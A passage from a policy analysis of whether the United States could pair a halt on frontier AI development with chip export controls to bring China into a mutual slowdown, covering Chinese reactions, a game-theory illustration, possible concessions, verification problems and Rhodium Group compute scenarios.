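These purchase limits weaken the case for using chip sales as a reward. A government that leaves hundreds of thousands of H200s in a warehouse is unlikely to accept a halt in exchange for more of them. The limits also suggest that Beijing doesn't see the next year or two of AI development as decisive, since it has given up computing power now to help Huawei later. Beijing could change its mind if the US halted. If 600,000 chips really are in Hong Kong, it could release them on the first day of a halt, and American officials could do little to stop it. Releasing them would speed up Chinese research by about 8%, by the rough square-root relation used earlier.

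### How a halt and chip denial fit together

Amodei wants to slow AI development while denying China chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September essay urged the US government to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands and to act against smuggling and remote access. He argued that a longer lead would give democracies more time for safety work. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. In November he repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

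The AI Futures Project would instead negotiate with China before trying to slow it down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to "buy time and signal seriousness to China", then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume development only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. It would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary, whereas Amodei mentions one only sparingly.

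If the US held six months of talks before imposing new restrictions, computing power inside China would grow by 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the rate forecast earlier for 2027. That is about a third of the present stock, and later controls could not remove it. Lifland might reply that this growth is acceptable in exchange for a better chance of an agreement, since even strict controls would provide only a fraction of the time he thinks necessary.

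Goldstein and Salib also want a mutual agreement, but they doubt that an American example would be enough. They would have Washington threaten throttling but not carry it out if China agreed to pace its development too. Unlike immediate denial, a threat would leave Beijing with something to lose by refusing. After the reversals of 2025, however, Chinese officials may not believe it.

Others reject the halt. House Speaker Mike Johnson argues that a moratorium would give up the American edge, and Bessent wants AI companies held accountable for what they build but also wants to stay ahead of China. Huang also opposes denying chips to China. He said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). He and others who favour sales expect controls to speed up Chinese self-reliance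 and waste the influence that comes from supplying a customer. Bessent and Huang thus both want American developers to continue but disagree about who should get the chips. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that opponents of pacing misread China's capabilities.

China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's September essay almost as if the US government had written it, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts that Chinese cooperation will eventually be needed while openly seeking to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

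Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that any slowdown would happen. American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", he said in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The interviews appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper that chose whom to interview, so they are better evidence of the official line than of Chinese opinion. Still, Xiang's description of the essay is accurate, and a Chinese negotiator would surely make the same point.

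China's official position leaves room for talks. In October its commerce ministry protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI companies, but the same statement urged Washington to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism" (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Trump and Xi had agreed in September to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and in November they reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Neither agreement limits AI development. The chip dispute was still unresolved after the two leaders met in Shenzhen (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Even before the Washington summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues expected little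 agreement on AI (*AI Safety*, 2026).

### Containment or an invitation to overtake

Beijing has to infer American intentions from American actions. It can learn little from chip denial, because a government that only wanted to keep China behind would deny it chips anyway. Such a government would not impose a halt that is expensive for American companies, so Beijing can learn more from a halt.

Combining a US halt with restrictions on chips and cloud access makes the motive for the halt harder to judge. Chinese officials could see it as an attempt to keep the United States ahead, especially if they suspected that American companies were still improving models in private. But a halt without those restrictions gives Beijing a reason to delay negotiations. Chinese developers could catch up within months at their recent pace, and Beijing could then negotiate as an equal or refuse to negotiate.

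Whether it is worse to restrict China too much or too little depends on what Chinese leaders already want. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. If Chinese leaders agree, the main obstacle is doubt that the United States would keep its promise, and new restrictions could increase that doubt. If they would rather overtake a halted rival than stop alongside it, reassurance won't be enough, and Washington has to make continuing alone less attractive.

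An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects interact. Suppose Beijing values a mutual halt at 5, overtaking the United States at 8, and a renewed race in which it fails to overtake at 2. If its chance of overtaking is *p*, continuing alone is worth

8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 6*p*.

Beijing prefers the mutual halt as long as *p* is below one half. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that the Americans would cheat, and values that outcome at 0, the mutual halt is worth only 4 and Beijing accepts it only if *p* is below one third. Chip denial that lowered *p* from 0.45 to 0.40 but created this much distrust would lead Beijing to reject a halt it would otherwise have accepted.

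Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how it really values the possible outcomes. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American who recently met Communist Party advisers and AI laboratory directors recalls bringing up the nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark in an opinion article, but it suggests that some in Beijing might think China would gradually lose even under a mutual agreement. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research, which would at least show whether they fear the same things.

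The United States could make denial look less like containment by applying the same limit to everyone. A ban on frontier training that covered OpenAI and Mistral as well as Moonshot would be harder to describe as an attack on China, though it would cause the disputes with allies described earlier. Washington could also publish in advance the conditions for tightening or lifting each control. Beijing would then know that the restrictions were tied to the halt and would end with it.

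### What the United States could offer

China has clearly given something in return for only one concession on technology, relief from the affiliates rule. It would probably also value licences to rent chips abroad, judging by its commerce ministry's protest against the remote access rule. It would value lithography machines and their servicing most, because they would help it end its dependence on foreign chips.

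Some of these concessions would be much easier for Washington to reverse than others. It can end a cloud rental in minutes, but chips delivered to China work for years, and a lithography machine keeps producing more of them. Lithography machines are therefore both the most valuable concession and the hardest to reverse. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, a president would need its consent to offer them.

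The suspension of the affiliates rule is a useful model for relief because the restrictions would return unless BIS acted. In a mutual halt, Washington could suspend controls for two months at a time and renew the suspension only if inspectors found no violations. A 100-day training run would last longer than one such period, so inspectors would have a chance to find it before it finished. But Beijing would value such short-term relief less, because a Chinese company would be unlikely to build its business on rented chips that it might lose in two months.

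None of these offers fully answers Goldstein and Salib's point that China won't accept second place permanently. A common ceiling on capability might, because both countries would agree not to exceed it and China could develop up to it. Chinese developers would probably reach a frozen American frontier within a year or two even under strict controls, so the United States would be giving up a lead it was likely to lose anyway. The ceiling would still require a measure of capability that both governments trusted and access to models that companies had not released.

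### Would Beijing believe the halt?

The steps American companies have taken so far would not persuade a sceptic such as Ma Jihua, who could cite them as evidence that no company will really slow down. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly understates the delay. Amodei also proposed a waiting period before companies may use a new model for AI research. Lifland calculates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait.

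A legal halt would be more convincing, since Congress would have to vote publicly to repeal it. But Chinese officials could not confirm from outside that companies were obeying it. If American developers had to use all their compute to serve customers, their data centres would stay as busy as before, and a satellite image would look the same whether the chips were running models for customers or training new ones. Beijing would need inspectors or technical checks inside American data centres, and Washington would want the same in China, so each government would have to give a rival access to some of its most sensitive sites.

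Washington's record of reversals also gives Chinese officials reason to doubt both its threats and its promises of relief. They have seen it give up controls quickly under pressure and issue a major new restriction three days before a summit. A deal that only the president had agreed to would be open to both doubts. A law that set out the halt, the controls and the conditions for lifting them would reduce those doubts but leave negotiators less room to bargain.

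### Bargaining before Chinese chips improve

Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough estimate of how long chip denial would remain valuable. In one scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, the United States ends H200 sales and strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access. For each scenario, Rhodium Group estimates what the ratio of installed American compute to all compute available to Chinese companies would be.

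If American compute is the same in both scenarios, comparing the ratios shows how much strict enforcement would cut Chinese compute. The last column uses the earlier formula to convert this cut into a delay, assuming that algorithms become six times as efficient each year. For 2027, the table uses the doubling that Rhodium Group attributes to strict enforcement.

| Year and growth of Chinese chip production | US advantage without strict enforcement | US advantage with strict enforcement | Cut in Chinese compute | Delay |
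|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 times | 12 times | 2-fold | 5 months |
| 2030, slow growth | 5 times | 17 times | 3.4-fold | 8 months |
| 2030, fast growth | 3 times | 5 times | 1.7-fold | 3 months |

The 2027 result is close to the earlier estimate that strict controls would cut Chinese compute by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4. After 2027, the effect of denying China chips depends on how quickly Chinese chip factories expand. If they expand slowly, the United States could threaten a longer delay in 2030 than it can now. If they expand quickly, the delay it could threaten would be about a third shorter, and a Chinese government that expected this would have a reason to stall in negotiations.

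American negotiators would therefore have to be careful about which controls they traded for a halt. They could lift the restrictions on cloud rentals and reimpose them later. If they lifted the restrictions on memory and lithography, they would make the fast-growth case more likely and weaken their position in every later round of talks.
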